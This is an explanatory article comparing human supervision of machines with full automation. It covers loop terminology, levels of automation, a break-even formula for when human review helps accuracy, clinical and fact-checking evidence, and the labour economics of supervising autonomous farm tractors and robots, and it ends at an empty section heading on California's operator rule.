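# Human supervision of automated systems compared with full automation

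## What it means to supervise a machine

In supervised automation, a machine does a task while a person approves its work, watches it, or can correct it. Under full automation, nobody checks the machine's individual decisions, although people may still design, license, repair and audit it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform.

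The choice between supervision and full automation comes up wherever a machine can do a job unaided but its owner, its maker or the law keeps a person there to supervise it, as on farms and in hospitals, cockpits and software companies. The supervisor may catch the machine's mistakes, but may also overrule it when it is right, stop paying attention, or cost more than the mistakes would have.

### One tractor, four arrangements

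The same tractor can pull the same planter over the same field in several ways. A person can sit in the cab and drive. The tractor can steer itself but stop at the end of each row until the farmer taps a phone to approve the next one. It can keep going while the farmer watches remotely through its cameras, ready to stop it or change its settings. Or the farmer can start it and not look again until the field is done.

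John Deere sells a tractor system that farmers can watch from a distance. A Deere manager told AgriNews (2025) that a farmer pulls into a previously mapped field, sets the tillage tool and leaves, then follows progress on a phone and adjusts the tool or the speed. John Deere's product page also lists live video and alerts for when the tractor senses an obstacle or a mechanical fault.

A farm in Kentucky comes closer to leaving the machine alone. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes the spring routine of Quint Pottinger, who woke his tractor's computer by text message at about 5:30 a.m., checked the cameras and pressed go by 6. The tractor then planted corn until around midnight. A person still drives the combine at harvest. Pottinger is supervising the planting if he checks the cameras through the day and would stop a jammed planter,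 but the same equipment is fully automated if nobody watches.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers say a human is "in the loop" when each output or action waits for a person's approval, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can redirect or stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest test for telling the two apart: asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process produces no output, while with a human on the loop, it runs by default.

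The test depends on the person's position, not their attention. A farmer who taps "approve" at every row without looking is in the loop but is a poor supervisor. Baum and Laux accept this consequence and argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than an approver who approves everything.

One machine can have both arrangements at once. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* describes an early version of Deere's machine that used six stereo cameras to cover the ground on all sides and stopped if an unknown object appeared. Several people then looked at the images independently. If they all agreed that it was a false alarm, they restarted the tractor, a process that took about 23 seconds. If something was in the way, the farmer got a notification and decided what to do. So the farmer was on the loop for the tilling, while humans, most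 of them far from the farm, were in the loop for driving on past an unknown object. Whether the tractor counts as supervised therefore depends on which decision is meant.

Baum and Laux count a person who reviews logs every week, or who sets limits in advance and revises them later, as a delayed form of human on the loop. Such a person can change how the machine behaves next week but cannot correct a row that the planter has already sown at the wrong depth, so the machine is fully automated at the level of the individual decision.

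In ordinary use, the phrase "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate origins. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback from which a model learns. Somebody who labels training pictures is therefore "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense but does not supervise the finished system when it acts.

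Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the "loop" metaphor for most decision systems. Early robotics had a real loop, in which information travelled from sensors to a controller and commands travelled back to the motors. A system that scores applications has no such return path, and they think the phrase "human in the loop" now serves mainly to make products sound safe. The complaint seems fair when a seller uses the phrase without explaining it. But the gate-or-switch test solves much of this problem, since it requires the speaker to say who can stop what, and when.

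### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At the time, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and no robot could do their work unaided, so the practical answer was a machine that a person supervised. In SUPERMAN, a system from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could store the steps for taking a nut off a bolt. The mechanical arm turned the nut, pulled, and measured the resistance, repeating these steps until the nut came off. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

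Sheridan and Verplank sorted the possible ways of dividing work between a person and a computer into ten levels. In the shortened form that later researchers mostly use, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
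| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

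Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the others. Everything up to level 5 needs the person, while from level 6 upward the machine acts by default. If a farmer falls asleep, the tractor stands still at level 5 but carries on at level 6.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An ordinary tractor automates only part of the acting, since the engine pulls while the farmer looks, thinks and chooses. Deere's tractor has cameras to gather information, software to analyse it and motors to act, but when it meets an unknown object, people choose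 what to do. A program that marks suspicious spots on a medical scan may do much of the analysis and none of the acting. All three are "partly automated", so a buyer or regulator would learn almost nothing from that description.

Researchers have disagreed about how far to rely on the scheme. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. A farmer with live video and remote depth adjustment may have a good deal of control over a self-steering tractor, yet a scale from 1 to 10 implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. Replying to a critique of such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions differ from real-life observations. The levels and stages are useful for describing what a machine does, but they are a much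 weaker guide to how well the person supervising it will perform.

### Where the human work goes

Full automation, or level 10, usually moves human work to other places and times instead of eliminating it. Parasuraman and colleagues made it a premise of their model that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Even for the tractor that Deere unveiled in 2022, Robotics 24/7 listed jobs that stayed with the farmer, who had to bring the machine to the field, configure it and start it. The farmer could then adjust speed and depth from a phone and would hear of any problem with the quality of the work.

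When no one watches the machine, even remotely, people still do four kinds of work. Designers decide in advance what the machine should do when it meets a ditch or a dog. Licensing bodies, where the law provides for them, decide whether a type of machine may operate and under what conditions. Mechanics and programmers repair it. Auditors review many past decisions for patterns that no single decision would reveal. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) takes a broader view and includes requirements, development, deployment and governance among the stages of a system's life in which people should be involved.

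Full automation differs from supervision mainly in scale. A person who taps to approve each row a tractor plants has twice as much work when there are twice as many rows, while a licensing examiner checks a tractor model once, whether it plants one field or ten thousand. This is why full automation can be much cheaper, and also why a fault that the designers and examiners miss can recur in every machine of that model. Full automation also changes what the remaining people are good at, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

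Any estimate of the savings from automation has to include work that has moved elsewhere. If a farm takes the driver out of the cab and image reviewers in an office do part of the driver's job, the farm's wage bill falls by more than total human labour does.

### Person alone, machine alone, both together

To find out what a supervisor contributes, a researcher needs to measure how well the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together perform the same task. Of the three, studies most often lack the measurement of the machine alone.

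Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, classified pictures of birds. In both tasks, people saw the machine's prediction and then made the final decision. The interface, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy were the same in both.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Both together |
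|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To measure what human supervision adds, a study must test the machine alone. Comparing people alone with people using the machine measures only what the machine adds. By that comparison, the hotel review task looks like the bigger success, with a gain of 14 percentage points compared with 9 points for the bird task. Relative to the machine alone, however, human involvement lowered accuracy by 4 points on hotel reviews and raised it by 17 points on birds.

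Vaccaro and colleagues call it augmentation when the pair beats the person alone, and synergy when the pair beats both the person alone and the machine alone. The hotel reviews show augmentation without synergy, while the birds show both.

Most studies can test only augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, but only 171 of them came with a test of the AI alone. Across all the effects, people working with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171, they did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever partner did better alone. Vaccaro et al. acknowledge that this second figure comes from a small group of experiments that may differ from the rest, so its exact size is less reliable than its direction,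 which matches that of the 2024 review.

Measuring how well a machine performs alone is sometimes easy. Where a person approves each output, a researcher can record what the machine proposed before the person saw it and score the proposals afterwards. This is harder with a person on the loop, who monitors the machine and intervenes when necessary. Once a farmer has stopped a tractor short of a ditch, nobody knows whether the tractor would have stopped by itself, and finding out takes a simulator or a field where a mistake hurts no one. If a machine cannot yet finish a task alone, researchers cannot compare supervision with full automation, and the useful question is which parts of the task to hand over.

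### Four yardsticks

"Better" in the comparison above meant more accurate, and accuracy is only one of four yardsticks on which supervision can succeed or fail.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, such as seeds planted at the proper depth or essays given the proper mark. Safety depends on how much harm the errors cause. A tractor that plants crooked rows is inaccurate, but even one with excellent average accuracy is unsafe if it fails once to notice a child. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may therefore still make the system safer by preventing a rare disaster. An experiment with a few hundred ordinary cases will probably not include such a disaster, and so will not show this benefit.

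Cost includes the supervisor's wages, the delay while a machine waits, and the work that has moved elsewhere. Cost was also why Pottinger automated. Morgan reports that after three years of drought the family had already cut fertiliser, employees and equipment, and that after a talk with his lender Pottinger had to either cut further or leave farming.

Responsibility concerns who answers for a mistake and whether that person had a real chance to prevent it. It can justify having a supervisor even when accuracy alone does not. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 review that comparing a person and machine together with the person alone is still useful when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. In such cases, testing the machine alone shows what is lost by requiring a person. If the law had required a human decision about each hotel review, there would have been four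 fewer correct answers in every hundred, and the work would have taken up the reviewers' time.

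## When a human check improves accuracy and when it harms it

A human check improves accuracy when the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce. This depends on the machine's error rate, *e*; the catch rate, *d*, which is the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor corrects; and the false override rate, *f*, which is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly changes.

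### The break-even error rate

After review, some of the machine's own errors remain because the supervisor missed them, a share of all cases equal to e(1 − d). The supervisor has also introduced new errors by changing outputs that were right, a share equal to (1 − e)f. Together:

error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate would simply be e, so review improves accuracy only if

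e·d > (1 − e)·f

A human check improves accuracy when the supervisor corrects more cases than they get wrong by overriding the system, which means that more than half of all overrides have to be right.

Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs from each of two machines.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 2% of the time |
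|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 60 | 12 |
| Errors the supervisor misses | 40 | 8 |
| Right outputs the supervisor spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 | 57 |

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. The reviewer would cut a 10% error rate to 8.5% but raise a 2% error rate to 5.7%. Review improves accuracy only when the machine's error rate is above f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors corrected and f is the share of correct answers wrongly changed. In this example, the threshold is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%.

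Even a 5% false override rate can lower accuracy, because it applies to far more cases than the catch rate does. A machine that errs 2% of the time produces 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so a supervisor improves accuracy only if the catch rate is more than 49 times the false override rate. This supervisor would have to cut the false override rate from 5% to about 1.2% to avoid lowering accuracy.

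A supervisor who approves everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, and leaves the error rate unchanged. A supervisor who ignores the machine and decides every case afresh replaces the machine's error rate with their own, which helps only if theirs is lower. A useful supervisor accepts a good machine's decisions nearly all the time and overrides them selectively.

The formula assumes only two possible answers, so changing a wrong one always makes it right. If a machine marks essays out of 20, a supervisor can replace one wrong mark with another, so the catch rate should count only corrections that end in the right mark. The example also holds d and f constant from one machine to the next, which is less realistic. A better machine probably leaves harder errors behind, which lowers the catch rate. People may also overrule a machine less as they come to trust it, which lowers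 false overrides but tends to lower catches too. The formula is therefore exact for a trial in which all three rates have been measured, but only a rough guide to what will happen when someone installs a better machine.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far every error has counted the same. Let M be the cost of a machine error that nobody corrects, W the cost of a wrong override, and K the cost of one check, including wages and delay. Review is then worth having if

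e·d·M > (1 − e)·f·W + K

Suppose the same supervisor reviews the machine that errs 2% of the time. A missed error costs $1,000, a wrong override costs $20, and each check costs $5 in the supervisor's time. On average, review prevents $12 of harm per case (0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000) and causes about $1 of harm through wrong overrides. After the cost of the check, the owner saves about $6 per case, even though review almost triples the share of wrong outputs. At these rates, review loses money if a missed error costs less than about $500.

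Vaccaro and colleagues name radiology and bail decisions as fields in which rare errors can have extremely serious consequences. The case for human review depends on wrong overrides doing little harm. A supervisor who can only stop a tractor wastes a few minutes by stopping it needlessly, but a doctor who overrules a machine that has correctly found a tumour causes the tumour to be missed. A sound calculation needs to include how often supervisors catch the machine's errors and how often they wrongly override it, with false alarms and misses counted separately.

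### Catch rates and override rates in clinics

Few studies report these rates directly, but they can be calculated from the case counts in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which brings together seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, saw the machine's answer, and then made a final decision.

| Task | Machine's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even error rate | Error after review |
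|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Heart tracings | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 37.8% | 33.6% |
| Bleeding in bowel videos | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 25.2% | 22.1% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Colorectal lesions | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |

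The clinicians were less accurate than the machine in the first four studies and more accurate in the last three. The knee radiologists did worse than the machine even though they caught two thirds of its mistakes, because they also overturned one in five of its correct answers. The colorectal endoscopists caught only 42% of the mistakes but overturned about one in eighteen correct answers, and their review reduced the total number of errors by more than a quarter.

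All seven machines had high error rates, of at least 16%. The lowest break-even point in the table is 11.5%, so if these clinicians had kept the same habits when checking a machine that erred 5% of the time, they would have reduced accuracy in all seven tasks. They might not have kept those habits with a more accurate machine. Five of the studies used simulated machines, so only the spinal and colorectal results involve a real product, and the spinal study had just seven orthopaedists.

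Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the break-even rule. If the final decision always keeps an answer on which person and machine agree, the pair is more accurate than either partner alone if and only if each partner corrects the other more often than it misleads the other. In all four failures, the machine corrected people more often than it misled them, but people overruled the machine wrongly more often than rightly.

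In everyday practice it is much harder to tell whether overrides are good. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced a program to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the program flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, though some individuals still rejected about half. The override rate alone cannot show whether this was progress, because the radiologists may have stopped rejecting correct findings or stopped catching false ones, and the hospital's records would look the same either way. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is too blunt a measure to settle the question.

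### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, each of which included a test of the machine alone. The review reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary, so a g of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
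|---|---|---|
| Both together against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Both together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the results apply fairly directly to supervision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The hotel-review and bird experiments fit this explanation. The machine was wrong 27% of the time in both. In the bird experiment, people lowered the error rate to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the machine's mistakes. In the hotel-review experiment, the error rate rose to 31%, so people must have changed at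 least one in eighteen of the machine's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

The overall figure of −0.23 uses a demanding baseline, the better of the person and the machine working alone. Identifying the better one takes hindsight, since a hospital often cannot know in advance whether its radiologists or a program will do better on its patients. Chance also raises the baseline a little, because a partner with a lucky sample is more likely to be chosen. Where the machine was better, −0.54 is the loss from adding a person. Where the person was better, +0.46 is the gain over the person alone, and the gain over the machine alone must have been larger. The overall average therefore understates what supervisors added to machines in these experiments, and the separate figures are much more informative.

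The review's search ended in June 2023, and machines have since become more accurate at many tasks. If the same split still holds, people would now reduce accuracy on tasks where they used to improve it.

The kind of task also seemed to matter. When people chose among fixed options, the human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = +0.19), but it was based on only 34 effects and the interval included zero. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

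In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyze the review's 74 papers and object that the experiments gave people little chance to become good supervisors. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants learned the outcomes in only 10 of the 74 papers.

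Those 10 did somewhat better. Compared with its better member alone, the pair averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among studies that also explained the machine's answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may only make a machine more persuasive if people can't find out how often it is wrong.

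The evidence for this is thin. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 effects, and its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with case-by-case data, they also found that participants learned to side with a better-performing machine when they had informative signals. This helps, mostly by reducing false overrides, but someone who learns only to defer will approach the machine's accuracy without exceeding it.

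### Radiologists who saw the machine's reading

Much of the research on supervision uses online volunteers, who may be bad at the task. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, instead tested 227 professional radiologists on the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the machine's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, whereas the machine had only ever been given X-rays.

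Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the machine outperformed 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85. A statistical model that combined its predictions with the radiologists' judgements scored 0.88, so those judgements contained useful information that the machine's predictions did not.

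Seeing the machine's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the machine's, but on average no closer to the panel's. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave a condition a very low probability and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one. Clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes, one of which is that radiologists give the machine too little weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, multiplies the odds of disease by the strength of each new piece of evidence. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour, the machine's evidence had a weight of 0.26, where full use would be 1, while their own judgement had a weight of 0.88. If the machine's prediction should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10, radiologists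 responded as if it had multiplied them by 1.8.

Underweighting alone cannot explain why the predictions sometimes did harm, since a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better informed. The radiologists also double-counted evidence, treating the machine's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both were based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The machine then gives a raised probability, entirely because of the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 50%, because the prediction adds no new information, but one who counts the shadow twice will go higher.

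The effect of the machine's predictions varied with how double-counting would move the radiologist's assessment. In about a quarter of readings, double-counting would move the assessment in the right direction without going too far, and the predictions reduced the average distance from the panel's assessment by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about half, double-counting would move it in the right direction but possibly too far, and the distance grew by 0.032. In the remaining 23%, double-counting would move it in the wrong direction, and the distance grew by 0.042. Weighted by frequency, these gains and losses almost exactly cancel, so the average effect was close to zero.

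The radiologists in this experiment used the machine's predictions as advice and did not have to approve a finished diagnosis, so the results may not fully apply to a person who signs off each output. But an approver must also decide how much weight to give the machine's answer relative to their own. The researchers found it better to give most cases either to the machine or to an unaided radiologist than to have radiologists consult the machine.

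### Why different information is worth more than a second look

Clinical history helped because it included information that the X-ray didn't show, such as whether the patient had a persistent cough. An opaque patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

A human check can correct more of a machine's errors when the human and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose a machine and a radiologist are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans. If both misread the same faint shadows, perhaps 80 of those errors coincide. The radiologist is then right on only 20 of the scans the machine gets wrong, so even perfect judgement about when to overrule it would leave 80 errors. If their errors were unrelated, only about 10 would coincide, and perfect judgement could remove the other 90.

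It is difficult to judge perfectly when to overrule the machine. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist would also be wrong on 90 scans that the machine got right, and to the radiologist those disagreements feel much like the ones where the machine is wrong. Separate information helps here as well, because it gives the supervisor a specific reason to overrule. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a statistical formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good its record.

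A farmer who watches a tractor's camera feed has roughly the same information as the tractor's software. If the farmer also knows that a drain burst in the north corner last week, they can stop the tractor before it sinks there, and they don't need to second-guess its steering anywhere else. A supervisor with information the software lacks can have both a high catch rate and a very low false override rate, which someone rereading the same data will struggle to achieve.

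The advantage radiologists get from seeing clinical histories may not last, since it exists only while the machine lacks them. Agarwal and colleagues explain that these histories are hard to use for training because of privacy law and the work of preparing them. A hospital that overcame those obstacles would probably get a better machine, and its radiologists would have less to add.

### Supervising a stronger model

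People can also waste their independent information by trusting it too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a 2024 fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. For each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model. Unlike the model, they could search the web.

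Participants who judged whether statements were true with the help of a model's estimates were right 73.5% of the time, against 73.3% for the model alone. Whether they improved on the model depended on how certain it was. When it was completely unsure, they got 62% right, compared with 50% for guessing. When it put the probability that a statement was true below about a third or above about 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer. They did worse in those cases mainly because they were overconfident in their own research, not because they distrusted the model, as the radiologists did. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the model's estimates would have added only 0.1.

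In an August 2026 revision, the researchers asked what would happen if the same people supervised GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026.

| Model | Model alone | People decide every case after seeing its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% |

Human decisions raise accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with GPT-4o but lower it by 3.4 points with the strongest version of Sol. This fits the break-even formula, in which a human check goes from helping to harming as the machine's error rate falls. People still improved accuracy on the minority of statements for which Sol's confidence was low.

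The right-hand column is a projection. Agarwal and colleagues took people's accuracy in 2024 at each level of machine confidence and applied it to the newer model's estimates. In an earlier test, this method predicted the accuracy of five different arrangements to within 1.6 percentage points. But it assumes that people respond to a stated probability of 90% in the same way whichever model it comes from, and two more years of using AI may have made them more willing to accept such a figure.

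Errors in the answer key may also make human supervision look more useful than it is. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The sample is small, but if the same proportion held throughout, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%, and its supervisors would have far fewer mistakes to catch.

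## What supervision costs on a farm with field robots

A field robot rarely needs a person's whole attention. It may work alone for 20 minutes, then stop at a fallen branch and need a few minutes of help. The cost of supervising it therefore depends largely on how many robots one person can look after.

### How many robots one person can watch

Neglect time is how long a robot runs before it needs help, and interaction time is how long the person spends on each intervention. If the robots stop one after another, then

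robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help. While one robot runs, a supervisor has time to help five others, so one person can manage six robots.

Travel counts as interaction time. If the person must drive 10 minutes to reach each stopped robot, an intervention takes 14 minutes and the formula gives 2.4, so one person can supervise about two robots. For one person to supervise six again, each robot would have to run for 70 minutes between stops. A camera that lets the person restart a robot from a distance may therefore save more labour than a large improvement in reliability.

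The formula also assumes that no robot waits for repair. In practice, several may stop at once and form a queue. If running and repair times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 20 and 4 minutes, a stopped robot in a group of six waits nearly 6 minutes on average before its repair begins. About four of the six robots are then running on average, instead of the five the formula gives.

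The GUSS orchard sprayer has a high ratio of robots to people for a commercial machine. The company's chief operating officer told Rice Farming (2026) that one person with a laptop, sitting in a pickup truck beside the field, monitors up to eight sprayers. One person can keep eight running only if each sprayer works for at least seven minutes for every minute of help it needs. Eight is the maker's maximum, not a measured average.

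Economists mostly have to assume intervention rates. *Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation* (Ørum, Tamirat and colleagues, 2023) models a 200-hectare Dutch farm using Robotti, a Danish field robot, with 5, 15 or 30 minutes of remote supervision per robot hour. At those rates, one person would have time to supervise twelve, four or two robots. But each move between fields took 30 minutes, compared with 6 for a tractor. With tools 3 metres wide and a top speed of 5 km/h, the robot needs nearly seven hours for a 10-hectare field, so moving it adds over 4 minutes of labour per working hour, which almost doubles the 5-minute supervision figure. Ørum and colleagues allowed only one robot per person because nobody in the area had yet shown that a person could monitor a fleet in the field.

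### The Harper Adams farm model

Harper Adams University in England grew wheat and barley with autonomous machines in its Hands Free Hectare project. Its economists then modeled a whole farm to estimate what such machines would be worth at a commercial scale.

The model is a linear program, a method for finding the most profitable plan within fixed limits. It starts with a list of possible activities, such as growing a hectare of wheat. Each activity *j* earns a return *c*ⱼ and uses an amount *a*ᵢⱼ of each resource *i*, such as land or labour, of which the farm has *b*ᵢ. The computer chooses how much of each activity to do, *X*ⱼ, so as to

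maximise Σ cⱼXⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼXⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every resource i

Supervision is a labour cost because each hour of robot work takes up some fraction of an hour of a person's time. Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, compared three fractions. At 10%, the farmer is on call. At 50%, a person must stay at the field but can spend half the time on other work, such as ordering supplies from a parked vehicle. At 100%, the person does nothing but watch. In the model, all the farm's robots are in the field at the same time, so one supervisor can cover them all.

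The economists ran the model for farms of 66, 159, 284 and 500 hectares. The average farm in the English West Midlands is 66 hectares, and the average British grain farm is 159. Constant on-site supervision removed almost all the benefit of autonomy for small and medium farms. On the 66-hectare farm, wheat cost more to produce than with ordinary tractors, while on the 500-hectare farm it cost about £11 a ton less.

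This gap arises because a large farm spreads one supervisor's wage over several machines, while a small farm pays the same wage to have very few watched. A supervision rule written for safety therefore also gives farms a reason to grow. But this depends on letting one person watch every robot, and a law requiring a supervisor for each machine would remove much of the large farm's advantage.

Lighter robots might also offset the cost of their supervisors by compacting the soil less, which could raise yields. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues calculated that with a 10% yield gain, which nobody had tested in the field, wheat under constant supervision would cost £152 a ton on the smallest farm and £109 on the largest, making the robots competitive at every farm size.

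In *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023) used the same model to ask how much supervision a farmer would choose if no law required any. They compared four scenarios in which the robots needed different amounts of help, and looked for the point at which a farmer would do better to supervise in the field than remotely. The most profitable level of supervision ranged from 13% to 85% of the machines' field time, depending on how many interventions the job needed, where the supervisor was, and how many robots were working.

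The earlier example shows why the range is so wide. A supervisor who travels for 10 minutes and works for 4 spends 14 minutes on each stop. Once the robots in a field together stop more than about four times an hour, staying in the field takes less labour than travelling to each stop. Farmers with unreliable robots would therefore choose heavy supervision without any law, so a rule requiring 100% supervision mostly burdens farmers whose robots seldom need help.

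### Large tractors in the American Midwest

The British studies concern fairly small machines that a farmer buys outright. *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines* (Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) adapts the Harper Adams model to a 2,610-hectare maize and soybean farm in Indiana with two large tractors, a combine harvester and a sprayer. In this model, the farmer pays for autonomy hardware on each vehicle and a per-hectare subscription for every operation.

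Strine and colleagues ran 72,026 scenarios, varying the intervention time from 6 to 54 minutes per machine hour, along with field efficiency, prices, wages, working hours and whether the farm could hire anyone. In the scenario they thought most likely in the near term, the machines needed 6 minutes of help an hour and worked 18 hours a day, 80% as efficiently as with a driver. Hardware cost $40,000 per vehicle and the subscription $7.41 per hectare per operation. Their best case had full efficiency, a 21-hour day, $30,000 hardware and a $2.47 subscription. The table compares the farm's return, before any payment for the owner's labour and land, with that of a conventional farm paying hired workers $30 an hour.

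| Scenario | Hired hours | Hectares farmed | Change in return per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, workers available | 1,536 | 2,610 | baseline |
| Autonomous, near-term | 131 | 2,610 | −$63.41 |
| Autonomous, best case | 67 | 2,610 | −$7.70 |
| Autonomous, best case without subscription | 67 | 2,610 | +$15.02 |
| Conventional, no workers to hire | 0 | 1,084 | −$1,631.20 |
| Autonomous, near-term, no workers to hire | 0 | 2,610 | −$81.60 |

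Autonomy removes nearly all the hired labour but still loses money, because a farm with such large machines already uses little labour per hectare. In the best case it saves 1,469 hired hours, worth about $17 per hectare, but the cheapest subscription costs about $23 per hectare. The farmer would gain by switching only if wages rose above $44 an hour.

A farmer who cannot hire anyone can work only about 40% of the land with conventional machines while still paying for all the equipment, so autonomous machines are worth over $1,500 per hectare to that farmer.

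Every scenario that came close to a profit had the lightest supervision, with 6 minutes of intervention an hour. A farmer could also use the saved time to farm more land, but the gain is uncertain. In the near-term scenario, an expanded autonomous farm earned $107,272 more than an expanded conventional one if machinery costs stayed fixed, but $84,579 less if they rose in proportion to the area farmed.

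### California's operator rule

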